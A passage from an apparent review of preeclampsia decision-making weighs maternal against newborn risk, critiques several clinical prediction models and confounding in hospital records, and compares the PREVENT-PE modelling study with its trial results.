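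It also depends on assuming that the mother's own risk falls each week until 38 weeks. The textbook chapter *Timing of Delivery* instead states that birth is always in the woman's best interest and that prolonging the pregnancy has no direct benefit for her. If so, a weight of 1 should mean delivering as soon as the disease appears. The Maricopa records don't show which view is right, because the odds of maternal harm at 33 or 34 weeks were close to those at 39 or 40, with a wide interval (odds ratio 1.06, 0.67 to 1.62).

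### The break-even weight

An invented example shows how α decides a case in which neither option is worse on both sides. Suppose that delivering now carries a 2% risk of harm to the mother and an 8% risk to the newborn, while waiting carries risks of 5% and 6%. The combined scores, in percentage points, are:

- Deliver: 2α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 6α
- Wait: 5α + 6(1 − α) = 6 − α

The two scores are equal when 8 − 6α = 6 − α, which gives α = 0.4. Delivery has the lower score when α is above 0.4, and waiting does when it is below. Delivery adds 2 points of newborn risk and removes 3 points of maternal risk, so the break-even weight can also be calculated as 2 ÷ (2 + 3).

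The same shortcut works on figures from the dissertation. For severe preeclampsia at 33 weeks, waiting a week and then delivering lowered the newborn's risk by 25 percentage points and raised the mother's by 7, so delivering at once is better only if α is above about 0.78. For gestational hypertension at 38 weeks, waiting lowered the newborn's risk by 2 points and raised the mother's by 11, so delivering at once is better if α is above about 0.15. Almost any weight a clinician might choose would favor delivery in the second case. The first result is less convincing, because a drop of 25 points in one week is hard to believe with so few women in the data.

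In the pooled preeclampsia trials, planned delivery lowered maternal risk by 1.8 percentage points and raised newborn risk by 3.8. The break-even weight on maternal risk is 3.8 ÷ (3.8 + 1.8), or about 0.68, although the trials' confidence intervals could put it almost anywhere between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, waiting has the lower weighted risk. But equal weights count a mother's stroke the same as a newborn's low blood sugar, which few people would accept.

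The meaning of a 0.5 weight depends on which events the composites include, so it isn't a neutral setting. The trials' maternal list contained only grave complications, while the Arizona list was so broad that about one in five healthy women had a complication on it. A weight that seems right for one tool could be badly wrong for the other.

### Three ways to show it

A screen could present the invented case in three ways:

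| Display | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| One combined score, with α set at 0.5 | Deliver: 5.0. Wait: 5.5. |
| Two separate risks | Deliver: mother 2%, newborn 8%. Wait: mother 5%, newborn 6%. |
| Range of α | Deliver if α is above 0.4. Wait if α is below 0.4. |

The combined score is the quickest to read but also the easiest to misread. The scores for delivering and waiting are nearly equal, although waiting multiplies the mother's risk by two and a half. If the designer had chosen a weight of 0.3, the scores would be 6.2 for delivering and 5.7 for waiting, and the advice would reverse without any change in the medical facts. A clinician who saw only the scores could not tell that the advice depended on the weight.

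Showing the risks separately avoids this and lets the clinician check each figure against the patient. The people in the room must then weigh the risks themselves, which may be hard to do quickly or consistently. The range of α helps by showing whether a disagreement about values would change the choice. Demirtas comes closest to this display by reporting five weights rather than one.

The 2026 analysis *Evaluating childbirth options for women with obesity* uses a similar approach. The researchers invented stakeholders with extreme priorities and checked which options still scored well. Vaginal birth options generally scored highly across the different weights, so people with very different values could agree on them.

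Few patients or clinicians will know what an α of 0.4 means, so a screen could put it in words: "Delivery has the lower combined risk unless harm to the newborn counts more than one and a half times as much as harm to the mother." It should also show how uncertain the threshold is. If the mother's risk with waiting might be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the break-even weight could be anywhere from 0.67 (at 3%) to 0.29 (at 7%). The best display for clinicians would probably show the separate risks with the worded threshold below them, since the combined score adds no further information.

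### Whose weight?

Clinicians, guideline writers or the pregnant woman could set the weight. Clinicians know what the complications look like, but their values may differ from those of the families who live with the result. *Values and Preferences of Preterm Infants’ Health Outcomes*, a 2026 review of 24 studies, found that parents and people born preterm valued survival above all. Professionals valued it less when it came with a risk of disability. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

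Guideline authors can at least set a weight in public, where others can challenge it, and apply it to everyone alike. A single weight suits emergencies and options that are worse for both mother and baby, but it suits closer choices less well because patients disagree with one another. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues (2011) asked 24 women who had recently had complicated pregnancies, 30 professionals and 27 laypeople to value imagined outcomes for mother and baby together. In one exercise, participants stated how much of the mother's life, up to ten years, they would give up for both to be in full health. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 among professionals but only 0.20 among patients.

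The pregnant woman has the best claim to choose α. She bears the maternal risk and will usually raise the child who bears the newborn risk. Many women would accept considerable danger for the baby's sake, so letting her choose does not mean setting α at 1. British law also supports letting her choose. *What matters to you?*, the study of birth planning in chronic hypertension, notes that since the Montgomery ruling of 2015, consent has to reflect what the patient may want to know, not what the doctor thinks she should be told.

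In that study, only 19 of 55 sets of case notes recorded the woman's involvement in planning the birth (18 of 44 for births at term and 1 of 11 for earlier births). Notes can omit conversations, but a researcher who sat in on 18 appointments saw only about a third of the women offered a choice of when or how to give birth. One woman chose induction at 38 weeks over waiting until 40. Another got her date moved from 38 weeks to 39 only after she questioned it. One doctor said the approach depended on the clinician. The data are from 2017 and 2018 and cover only three hospital trusts, but they show how easily a doctor's weighting can replace the woman's without anyone saying so.

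Asking a woman for her α would not solve this, because her answer would depend heavily on how she was asked. Bijlenga and colleagues used three methods: a rating scale from 0 to 100, trading years of life, and choosing between two scenarios. For the same patients, their results imply that a mother's week of severe illness with lasting problems has a weight, against a newborn's death, of about 0.20 with the rating scale, 0.03 with the trade of years and 0.48 with the choices. On the rating scale, the three groups differed much less than the methods did, from 0.20 for patients to 0.32 for professionals. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they agree with the researchers' conclusion that the method mattered more than the group.

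A deeper objection is that choosing a single α is a moral judgement presented as a technical setting. Abel, Dakin and colleagues (2024) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How are maternal and fetal outcomes incorporated when measuring benefits of interventions*, a review of 127 economic analyses of care in pregnancy. Fifty-nine analyses counted only the baby's outcomes and 13 only the mother's, usually without giving a reason. When analysts counted both, they most often added up the years of healthy life, so a stillbirth counted as the loss of an entire lifetime, more than the death of any adult. Others treated the loss of a baby only as a reduction in the mother's quality of life, which gives the baby very little weight. These analysts were in effect taking positions on whether a fetus counts as a separate patient, but Abel and colleagues found that they rarely said so. Preference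 weights in simulations of labour induction raise the same question, as do the scores from which algorithms learn treatment rules.

Publishing α would make the judgement visible, but a fixed weight cannot express everything a woman might care about. She might accept any number of short stays in neonatal intensive care to avoid a small risk of stroke, but not a risk that the baby would die. Some harms also affect both patients. One woman in the British study, whose previous baby had needed intensive care after an induction at 37 weeks, was "keen to bake this one for as long as possible". She also knew that waiting could lead to separation of the placenta, which would endanger both her and the baby. A clinician could discuss those outcomes with her without mentioning α, giving the risk of each under delivery and under waiting.

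## Preeclampsia models that predict complications or time to delivery

Demirtas had records of very few women who stayed pregnant with preeclampsia, which weakened the Arizona model's advice for severe disease. Researchers who pool records from many hospitals can study thousands of such women. Some have built models that estimate a woman's chance of a serious complication, and others have modeled how soon she will give birth. All of these models are for women who have preeclampsia or whose doctors suspect it, unlike the Fetal Medicine Foundation's risk model, which estimates the chance of developing it. The developers present these models as help with planning or timing the birth, but none of the models compares delivery with waiting.

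### PIERS-ML: the mother's next two days

Montgomery-Csobán, Kavanagh and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning-enabled maternal risk assessment*, aimed to improve on the fullPIERS calculator. They pooled records of 8,843 women with preeclampsia from 53 maternity units in 11 countries, including Uganda, Pakistan, Brazil and Canada. Their model, PIERS-ML, estimates a woman's chance of dying or having a serious complication within two days of her first assessment. In that time, 590 of the women (6.7%) had a serious complication and none died. Blood transfusions made up 30% of the recorded events and seizures 6%, so this composite outcome also combines harms of very different severity.

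PIERS-ML uses 18 inputs, including blood pressure, oxygen saturation, platelets and other blood counts, kidney and liver tests, and the woman's age and size. Two other inputs are her country's income per person and maternal death rate, so the same blood results can produce a different estimate in Uganda than in Canada. These country inputs are meant to save hospitals from adjusting the model themselves. The model excludes symptoms such as headache because they are subjective and staff record them inconsistently. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of patients.

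The researchers built the model on data from three quarters of the women, used another 1,107 women to set the boundaries between five risk groups, and kept the last 1,103 for testing. They then tested the model on 2,901 women at two hospitals in south-east England that had not contributed to the original data.

| Risk group | Estimated risk | Test women | Complication within two days | English women | Complication within two days |
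|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.5% or less | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Low | 0.6–3.0% | 321 | 7 (2.2%) | 1,512 | 17 (1.1%) |
| Moderate | 3.1–18.6% | 676 | 36 (5.3%) | 1,324 | 47 (3.5%) |
| High | 18.7–45.5% | 87 | 23 (26.4%) | 52 | 17 (32.7%) |
| Very high | 45.6% or more | 11 | 10 (90.9%) | 3 | 2 (66.7%) |

Researchers usually use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. Here, the AUC is the chance that a woman who has a complication gets a higher risk estimate than a woman who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PIERS-ML had an AUC of 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) in the test set and 0.76 (0.71 to 0.82) in England. For fullPIERS in the same test set, the abstract gives 0.68, but the results table gives 0.62.

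About a third of the women in the two highest-risk groups had a complication within two days, compared with about 2% in the two lowest-risk groups. But the very high group included only 11 women in the test data, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. A low-risk result is also less reassuring over a longer period, since 6.5% of the low-risk women had a complication at some point before going home.

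Montgomery-Csobán and colleagues say that the model identifies nearly 40% of women as needing a change in care. Most of the others are in the moderate group, which contained 61% of the test women and nearly half of the complications (36 of 76). In England, the moderate group contained more than half of the complications (47 of 83). A clinician who sees "moderate" learns little, because that group's 5.3% risk is close to the 6.9% average for all the test women.

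The exact percentages are also less reliable than the ranking. A statistical test showed imperfect calibration, and recalibration did not improve it, so the researchers emphasised the risk groups. A display should likewise show the complication rate observed in the woman's risk group instead of a precise prediction such as 12.4%.

A woman who waits needs more than one assessment, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence suggests repeating fullPIERS during her hospital stay. In *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia*, Yang, Montgomery-Csobán and colleagues (2025) tested daily use of fullPIERS and PIERS-ML for two weeks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds women who will have complications without many false alarms. PIERS-ML scored 0.65 on the first day, 0.52 on the second and between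 0.1 and 0.5 after that. The first-day score is too high because it includes the women whose records were used to build the model. On the 1,103 test women it was only 0.38, so the real decline is probably smaller than it looks. By the last two days, the model was not clearly better than guessing.

*Prediction of the risk of adverse outcome for women with preeclampsia* (Csoban, 2024), a thesis by the lead developer of PIERS-ML, describes a version designed for repeated use. Its AUC stayed above 0.70 on each of the first seven days and above 0.60 for two weeks. The thesis also describes a tool for patients with missing test results. Missing results are common enough that the model then in clinical use could produce an estimate for only 29.3% of 11,472 patients.

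### The 13-feature model: one score for mother and baby

PIERS-ML estimates only the mother's risk, while researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin combined harm to the mother and harm to the baby in one outcome. In *Validation of a machine-learning-based algorithm to predict preeclampsia-related adverse outcomes*, Hoyler, Rieger and colleagues (2026) reduced an earlier Charité model from 114 features to 13. The 13 features are the woman's age, height and weight; existing and new high blood pressure; gestational age; urine protein; systolic and diastolic pressure; raised liver enzymes; low platelets; and two blood proteins, sFlt-1 and PlGF, whose balance shifts in preeclampsia.

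The team trained the model on 1,634 patients with suspected or early signs of preeclampsia and validated it on 402 later patients at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.89 (0.84 to 0.93) in the later group. At the chosen cut-off, the model identified 73% of the cases with an adverse outcome, but only 46% of its positive results were correct, compared with 82% for the 114-feature model. Hoyler and colleagues suspect this fall is due to the smaller number of features. A simpler explanation is that adverse outcomes were about half as common in the later group (11.7% of patients, against 24.5%). At the earlier rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 65% of positive results would have been correct.

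A bigger problem is that the outcome combines different kinds of events. It includes HELLP syndrome and seizures in the mother, breathing problems and death in the baby, and any delivery before 34 weeks because of preeclampsia. Delivering a woman at 33 weeks to prevent a stroke therefore counts as an adverse outcome, even if mother and baby both do well. A high score might mean that the woman is in danger, that her baby is likely to be ill, or only that doctors usually deliver women like her early, and these possibilities could call for opposite decisions.

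Early delivery for preeclampsia affected 251 of the 401 training patients with an adverse outcome but only 4 of the 47 in the later group, so the model was predicting a rather different mix of events in that group. Gestational age also makes the task easier, because a woman seen at 35 weeks can no longer deliver before 34. The AUC of 0.89 therefore does not show that the model would beat PIERS-ML at PIERS-ML's harder task. Montgomery-Csobán and colleagues criticise the earlier Charité model for combining maternal and newborn complications, because the two do not rise and fall together. Hoyler and colleagues do not report calibration, and a model trained where outcomes were twice as common may well overestimate risk in the later group.

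### PEDeliveryTime and LATE-PE: how soon the birth will happen

Hoyler and colleagues also built two models that predict delivery within 14 days for women seen before 34 weeks and within 7 days for women seen later. Other teams have focused on time to delivery. Yang, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe a set of models called PEDeliveryTime in *Predicting interval from diagnosis to delivery in preeclampsia using electronic health records*. The details below come from the August 2024 version of their preprint, *Deep learning-based prognosis models accurately predict the time to delivery* (2022).

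Researchers trained neural network models to predict time to delivery using 1,533 cases at the University of Michigan, then tested them on 2,172 at the University of Florida. On average, the women gave birth about a week after diagnosis in Michigan and slightly sooner in Florida. The main model uses 12 features, including gestational age, severe features, blood pressure and common blood tests. Its C-index, the share of pairs of women whose order of delivery it predicts correctly, was 0.79 in Michigan and 0.74 in Florida. A separate model for women diagnosed before 34 weeks, for whom each extra day of pregnancy matters most, was less accurate, scoring 0.76 in Michigan and 0.67 in Florida.

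The accompanying app gives a score for each woman and shows where she would rank among the Michigan patients. It does not give a probability or a number of days until delivery, and the preprint reports no calibration. A clinician can see that a woman's score is in the top 10% for urgency but cannot tell from it whether she is likely to deliver tomorrow or next week.

The team proposes using the estimates to allocate hospital beds, decide on transfers and help women prepare emotionally. These uses are sensible, but the team also suggests in the preprint that an early forecast could reduce the need for close monitoring, which the data cannot support. The women in the records gave birth when they did partly because staff were monitoring them, so the forecast may not hold for women who are not monitored.

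In *Development and internal validation of the LATE-PE model for predicting time-to-delivery*, Vu, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied 266 women at three hospitals in northern Vietnam who had preeclampsia before 34 weeks and were suitable for waiting when admitted. LATE-PE estimates the probability of delivery by day 2 and by day 7 after admission from six predictors: gestational age, systolic pressure, urine protein, creatinine, platelets and a liver enzyme. In the study, 84 women had given birth by day 2, another 84 by day 7, and 98 stayed pregnant longer.

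The AUC was 0.73 for day 2 and 0.76 for day 7, after correcting for testing the model on its own training data. Gestational age alone had AUCs 0.11 and 0.08 lower. Calibration was good for day 2, with a slope of 1.02 (1 is ideal). For day 7 the slope was 0.81, so the predictions were too extreme, with high probabilities tending to be too high and low ones too low. No outside hospital has tested the model, and Vu and colleagues describe their web app as a prototype for research only.

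They propose using LATE-PE to plan steroids, magnesium sulphate and transfer to another hospital before the birth, but say it should not override established reasons for urgent delivery. The table below compares what each tool would give a clinician.

| Tool | What the clinician sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| PIERS-ML | The mother's risk group for the next two days | The baby's risks |
| 13-feature model | One risk for any listed harm to mother or baby, or an early delivery | Which patient is at risk, and of what |
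| PEDeliveryTime | How urgent her case looks compared with past patients | The risks to both mother and baby |
| LATE-PE | The probability of delivery by day 2 and day 7 | The risks to both mother and baby |

### Why past deliveries do not show when to deliver

In LATE-PE, a woman admitted at almost 33 weeks gave birth at 2.2 times the rate of an otherwise similar woman admitted at under 29 weeks. Her baby was more mature, so her doctors had less reason to wait, even if her disease was no worse. The forecast therefore includes the doctors' weighing of mother against baby, which is like an unstated maternal weight α. If those doctors routinely delivered too early, an accurate model would predict delivery times that were too early.

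Yang, Ballard and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' judgement affects the timing of delivery, but they doubt that this is a main concern because their models also worked in Florida. However, Michigan and Florida are both American academic centres, where doctors follow the same national guidelines. Those guidelines base the decision largely on gestational age and severe features, two of the most important predictors in the model. A model that mostly reproduced the guidelines would therefore be expected to perform well at both centres. Vu and colleagues state that their model describes the outcome of care at the hospitals they studied, not the natural course of the disease.

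Models of complications have a similar problem that is harder to notice. Suppose that 100 women look identical on every input. Doctors deliver 80 of them at once, and 2 of these women have complications. The other 20 wait, and 6 of them have complications. A model built from these records gives every woman the same risk:

0.80 × 2.5% + 0.20 × 30% = 8%

The 8% is perfectly calibrated, because 8 of the 100 women had complications. But it is an average over the doctors' choices to deliver or wait, so a clinician making that choice cannot use it. If waiting carries a 30% risk for all of these women, and the hospital waits with everyone because 8% seems low enough, 30 will have complications instead of 8.

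Showing the 2.5% and the 30% separately may not solve the problem. Suppose 20 of the 100 women had an aggressive form of the disease that their doctors recognised but did not record. Each of these women had a 40% risk of complications whether she delivered at once or waited, and the other 80 had no risk. Doctors delivered only 5 of the 20 at once because most of their babies were very small. Complications occurred in 2 of these 5 and in 6 of the 15 who waited. The observed rates are still 2.5% and 30%, even though the choice did not affect any woman's risk.

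This is called confounding, when the reasons for a treatment also affect the outcome. It can also make waiting look safer than it is, as it probably did in the Arizona data.

The PIERS-ML data show signs of confounding. Of the women with complications, 51% received magnesium sulphate, compared with 29% of the others, probably because doctors gave it to the women who worried them most. Stillbirths occurred in 16 of 138 pregnancies in the high-risk group but in none of 15 in the very-high-risk group, presumably because clinicians intervened quickly for the sickest women, as Montgomery-Csobán and colleagues suggest. With only 15 women, chance could also explain the difference. Either way, a display that showed a stillbirth risk of 0% for the sickest women would be dangerously misleading.

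### When a model seems to improve decisions

Decision curve analysis, a common way to judge whether a model would be useful, does not remove this problem. It gives credit for correct alarms and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ number of patients

Here p is the risk at which a clinician would act. A clinician who would act at 18.7%, the lower limit of the high-risk group, accepts about four false alarms for each correct one. PIERS-ML put 98 of the 1,103 test women at or above that level, and 33 of them had complications. The net benefit is (33 − 65 × 0.23) ÷ 1,103, or about 16 per 1,000 women. Acting on every woman would give a large negative net benefit.

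How to interpret that result depends on what "acting" means. In their study of daily predictions, Yang, Montgomery-Csobán and colleagues compare the models with immediate delivery for everyone and with waiting for everyone. If acting means delivery, the formula counts all 33 women as though delivery would have prevented every complication. Some complications would probably have happened anyway. The most common was a blood transfusion, and birth itself can cause the bleeding that makes one necessary. The calculation accounts for the baby only through p, which should be much higher at 28 weeks than at 36.

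Vu and colleagues define acting as preparing for a delivery, which suits their data better because preparation is useful whatever the reason for the birth.

### Risk under an action

For a patient with characteristics X, the risk under an action a is P(Y(a) = 1 | X), where Y(a) is the outcome if clinicians took that action. The ordinary prediction, P(Y = 1 | X), averages over the actions clinicians usually take.

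The definition must also specify how long the action lasts. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Risk-based decision making* with a different obstetric choice, between vaginal birth and caesarean section. Their hypothetical model covers women with high-risk pregnancies who are in labour at 36 weeks or later. Every hour, it uses information such as the baby's heart rate and the mother's blood pressure to estimate the chance that either of them will die or need intensive care within 72 hours of the start of labour.

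"Continue with a vaginal birth" could then mean two things:

- **Fixed throughout:** the woman has a vaginal birth whatever happens during the rest of labour.
- **Fixed for an hour, then usual care:** she continues for the next hour, after which doctors may perform a caesarean as they normally would.

Suppose the baby's heart rate drops three hours later. Under the first definition, nobody performs a caesarean, so the estimate includes harm that doctors would normally prevent. The second allows doctors to intervene, which is closer to real care, but the estimate then depends on how readily the hospital performs caesareans. Luijken and colleagues warn that such an estimate applies only in places with similar practice. A risk estimated in a hospital with an operating team always on site could be much too low for a hospital that has to call its surgeon in from home.

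They also consider a stated rule, such as performing a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate has stayed below 110 for three minutes or goes above 160. A rule lets care respond to events without depending on a particular hospital's habits.

### What a deliver-or-wait display needs

Delivery is irreversible, so "deliver now" needs only one definition. For waiting, a display needs to adapt "fixed for an hour, then usual care" to mean no delivery until the next planned review, then usual care. Keeping the decision to wait fixed throughout would mean refusing to deliver a woman even after a seizure, which no clinician would consider.

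Under usual care, if the next review is tomorrow, the estimates for delivering and waiting may be almost the same every day. A clinician could then keep choosing to wait without ever seeing estimates for the whole wait.

Defining waiting by a rule would be more useful, such as "wait until 37 weeks, but deliver earlier if any of these danger signs appears". The trials between 34 and 37 weeks tested something close to this, and the rule means the same thing in every hospital.

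Estimates for delivering now and for waiting should also end on the same date, some weeks after the latest likely birth. If they cover only the next two days, waiting will almost always look better for the baby, because a baby who has not been born cannot have a newborn illness. The mother's and baby's outcomes should also be estimated separately. Luijken and colleagues use a composite outcome for simplicity but say that separate risks might be more helpful in practice.

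Estimating these risks from hospital records is difficult because the records must contain every important reason doctors had for delivering or waiting, and must include similar women who delivered and who waited. Yang, Ballard and colleagues excluded women with HELLP syndrome or seizures because doctors deliver them within 48 hours regardless of the baby's condition. Developers therefore cannot use records to estimate what waiting would do to these women, but their doctors do not need a tool to decide. Estimation is easier for women at 34 to 37 weeks without severe features, because doctors differ over when to deliver them. Developers could also check their estimates against the pooled trial data. Averaged over women like those in the trials, the mother's estimated risk should be near 2.6% with planned delivery and 4.4% with waiting.

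### Steroids and transfer

Time-to-delivery models can be defended against much of this criticism. A doctor planning steroids or a transfer wants to know whether the woman is likely to give birth soon, whatever the reason. A forecast under usual care suits this purpose, as long as the hospital's practice resembles the practice in the data.

A forecast of time to delivery could help doctors decide when to give steroids. Domínguez-del Olmo, Melchor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protocol for the external validation of machine learning models for risk prediction* that a course works best in the week before birth and that repeated courses may cause long-term harm. Doctors therefore want to give a single course at the right time, which is hard when preeclampsia progresses unpredictably.

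LATE-PE is not yet accurate enough to justify delaying steroids. At its suggested cut-off for day 7, using the corrected accuracy figures, it would label about 43 of every 100 women as likely to stay pregnant for more than a week. About 17 of those 43 would give birth within the week. If doctors delayed steroids for those 17, some of the babies would be born without the full benefit of the drugs.

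Deciding whether to transfer a woman is a more promising use, since a false alarm usually means an unnecessary journey, while a missed case could mean a very premature birth in a hospital without newborn intensive care. But of every 100 women, 32 give birth by day 2, and LATE-PE would miss about 14 of them. A low predicted probability is therefore a poor reason to keep a woman in a hospital that could not care for her baby.

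Domínguez-del Olmo and colleagues are testing three models at several Spanish hospitals, including one that predicts delivery within seven days. Clinicians can see each model's output only after the birth, so the predictions cannot influence the delivery. The clinicians then rate how useful each prediction would have been for timing steroids, admission and delivery. Because they already know how the pregnancy ended, a correct prediction may seem more useful to them than it would have been at the time.

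## Timing birth by preeclampsia risk: a calculation and the trial that followed

About three quarters of preeclampsia cases develop at term, and no drug is known to prevent them. Aspirin from early pregnancy greatly reduces cases before 37 weeks but has little effect on later ones. Researchers at King's College London and its partner hospitals therefore asked whether clinicians could prevent term preeclampsia by delivering high-risk women's babies before the condition developed. They first tested the idea by calculation, using records from two English hospitals, and then ran a randomised trial at the same hospitals, so the predicted effect can be compared with the observed one.

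### A race between preeclampsia and birth

To identify the women at risk, the team used a model from the Fetal Medicine Foundation, a British charity, at a routine visit at 35 to 36 weeks. Leung, Goadsby and colleagues (2026) list the model's inputs in *Healthcare professionals' perceptions of the acceptability of the PREVENT‐PE trial*. These include the woman's age, height, weight and ethnic group, how she conceived, her previous pregnancies and the time since the last one, and any family history of preeclampsia. The model also uses whether she has chronic hypertension, diabetes, lupus or antiphospholipid syndrome (an autoimmune clotting disorder), along with her average blood pressure and blood levels of the proteins PlGF and sFlt-1.

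The model treats preeclampsia and birth as competing events. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Planned early-term birth reduces preeclampsia risk* (2026), it assumes that every woman would develop preeclampsia if her pregnancy continued indefinitely. Most women never do, because they give birth first. The model gives each woman a bell-shaped curve for the week in which she would deliver with preeclampsia if nothing else ended the pregnancy. For a low-risk woman, nearly all of the curve lies beyond 42 weeks. Each woman's history sets the curve's starting position, and the measurements then shift it earlier or later. *Assessment of risk for pre‐eclampsia at mid‐gestation to define subsequent care* also describes this two-step method.

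Let F(w) be the share of the curve that lies before week w. For a woman who is well at 36 weeks, the chance of preeclampsia by week b, if nothing else ends the pregnancy first, is:

(F(b) − F(36)) ÷ (1 − F(36))

In a simplified, invented example, a woman's history centres her curve on 54 weeks, with a standard deviation of 7 weeks. Her chance of preeclampsia by 41 weeks is about 3%. Worrying blood pressure and blood protein results then move the centre to 46 weeks, which raises her chance to (0.238 − 0.077) ÷ 0.923, or about 17%. If she gives birth at 39 weeks instead, the same curve gives about 9%, because preeclampsia has less time to appear, although her tendency to develop it is unchanged.

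This kind of estimate is close to a risk under an action, because a clinician could in principle look it up for any planned week of birth. It is accurate only if the other births in the original data happened for reasons unrelated to the women's risk of preeclampsia. The clinicians caring for those women did not see the model's estimates, but they knew about risk factors such as chronic hypertension and may have delivered some women early because of them.

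A hospital might not need the whole model. *Preeclampsia Screening*, a 2026 review, reports that third-trimester models combining PlGF with the woman's history perform about as well as the sFlt-1/PlGF ratio alone, although few studies have compared them.

### The 2023 calculation

Magee and colleagues' 2023 modelling study used two groups of women who had routine visits at King's College Hospital in London or Medway Maritime Hospital in Kent. One group of 57,131 had screening at 11 to 13 weeks, and the other, of 29,035, at 35 to 36 weeks. About 2% of each group developed preeclampsia at term.

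The researchers compared the model with criteria from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Under these criteria, a woman is at high risk if she has one major risk factor, such as chronic hypertension or diabetes, or two moderate ones, such as being over 40 and in her first pregnancy. At 35 to 36 weeks, each method labelled about a tenth of women as high-risk. The model's high-risk group included 66% of the women who later developed term preeclampsia, compared with 32% for the NICE group.

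The researchers then estimated how many cases of preeclampsia would have been prevented if every high-risk woman had given birth in a chosen week. They assumed that this would prevent half of the cases in that week and all later cases, since hospitals book inductions over the first few days of a week. In the later group, 619 women had term preeclampsia, and 409 of them were in the tenth of women that the model classed as high-risk. The published totals imply that about 78 of those 409 gave birth in week 37. Planned birth at 37 weeks would therefore have prevented 409 − ½ × 78 = 370 cases, or 59.8% of the 619. With the NICE criteria, the figure was 28.8%.

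For birth at 37 weeks, the number needed to deliver to prevent one case of preeclampsia was 6.9 with the model (2,542 ÷ 370) and 16.4 with the NICE criteria. Some of these women would have had an induction later anyway, so preventing one case with the model would take fewer than seven extra inductions. Screening early in pregnancy worked less well. Even with the model, it would have prevented at most 36.5% of cases, with 11 planned births for each case prevented.

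A policy of delivering all high-risk women at 37 weeks would mean early birth for nearly 9% of the population, in the week of term when newborn risk is highest. Magee and colleagues therefore also tested a schedule that set earlier dates for women at higher risk. For women with a risk below 1 in 50, care would stay the same.

| Risk of preeclampsia | Week of birth | Share of all women | Planned births | Cases prevented | Planned births per case |
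|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 or more | 37 | 1.6% | 350 | 126 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 2 to 1 in 5 | 38 | 2.7% | 509.5 | 90.5 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 5 to 1 in 20 | 39 | 8.2% | 1,242 | 108 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 20 to 1 in 50 | 40 | 9.8% | 857.5 | 29.5 | 29 |
| Total | | 22.2% | 2,959 | 354 | 8.4 |

The counts include half-cases because of the halving rule. The article reports 13.6 planned births per case for the 40-week group, but its counts work out to 29. The discrepancy matters because the average of 8.4 doesn't show the tenfold difference between the highest-risk women and those just above the threshold.

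The schedule would have prevented 57.2% of term preeclampsia, and only 1.2% of women would have had a planned birth at 37 weeks. Of the cases it would not have prevented, 80 (13% of the total) were in women below the threshold. Another 185 (30%) were in women above it who developed preeclampsia before their planned date.

The calculation assumed that every woman would accept her planned delivery date and that none would develop preeclampsia after the birth, though 25 women in the later group did. It also did not estimate harm to newborns, because Magee and colleagues considered their records unreliable for this due to confounding. They called for a trial. Vesna Garovic, an outside expert, told the medical news site MDedge that she agreed the results were promising but not enough to change practice.

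### The trial

Between May 2023 and November 2024, the trial, called PREVENT-PE, recruited women at their routine scan at 35 to 36 weeks. Women could join if they were carrying one baby with no known major abnormality and did not already have preeclampsia. Three quarters of the women invited agreed. The researchers randomly assigned 8,136 women to screening with the model or to usual care, and both the women and their clinicians knew the assignment.

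Women in the screening group were offered planned birth if their risk was 1 in 50 or more. The trial's registry entry on ISRCTN (2022) gives the same schedule as the calculation, with birth starting in the first days of the chosen week. According to NEJM Clinician, about 20% of the screening group reached the threshold, close to the 22% in the earlier records. In the usual-care group, clinicians followed national guidance and waited for labour or a medical reason to deliver.

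*The Lancet* published the results in December 2025. Goadsby, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Pre‐eclampsia risk‐stratified planned birth at term*, give the main outcomes with their confidence intervals:

| Outcome | Screening and offer | Usual care | Adjusted relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth with preeclampsia | 158 of 4,037 (3.9%) | 226 of 4,057 (5.6%) | 0.70 (0.58 to 0.86) |
| Emergency caesarean | 922 of 4,031 (22.9%) | 878 of 4,048 (21.7%) | 1.06 (0.97 to 1.15) |
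| Baby in neonatal unit for 48 hours or more | 261 of 4,031 (6.5%) | 275 of 4,048 (6.8%) | 0.96 (0.81 to 1.13) |

This is good evidence that the whole strategy, from screening to the offer of planned birth, reduces births with preeclampsia. Preventing one case required screening about 60 women and offering planned birth to about 12 of them. But the evidence comes from one team at two hospitals. The Fetal Medicine Foundation paid for both the calculation and the trial, and its founder, Kypros Nicolaides, was the trial's senior author, according to King's College London's announcement, *Planned birth at term reduces pre-eclampsia in those at high risk* (2025).

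### Why a predicted 57% became 30%

The calculation predicted that the schedule would prevent 57% of term preeclampsia, but the trial found a reduction of 30% (interval 14% to 42%). The calculation looks far too optimistic when judged by these percentages, although counting cases per thousand women changes the comparison.

| | Calculation | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia without the strategy, per 1,000 women | 21 | 56 |
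| Cases prevented, per 1,000 women | 12 | 17 (7 to 26) |
| Relative reduction | 57% | 30% |

In the trial, the strategy prevented at least as many cases as the calculation had predicted, but preeclampsia was more than twice as common as in the calculation, so preventing the same number of cases would be a smaller relative reduction. Preventing exactly 12 cases per 1,000 would have reduced preeclampsia by only 12 ÷ 56, or about 21%.

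The definition of preeclampsia probably explains much of the difference. Magee and colleagues used an American definition, which requires high blood pressure with protein in the urine or a fairly marked sign of organ trouble, such as platelets below 100. The trial used a broader international definition from 2021, which accepts platelets below 150 and smaller rises in liver enzymes. It also includes women with high blood pressure whose babies are very small, or whose scans show the placenta is working poorly. The trial measured preeclampsia by the American definition as a secondary outcome, which would allow a fairer test of the calculation.

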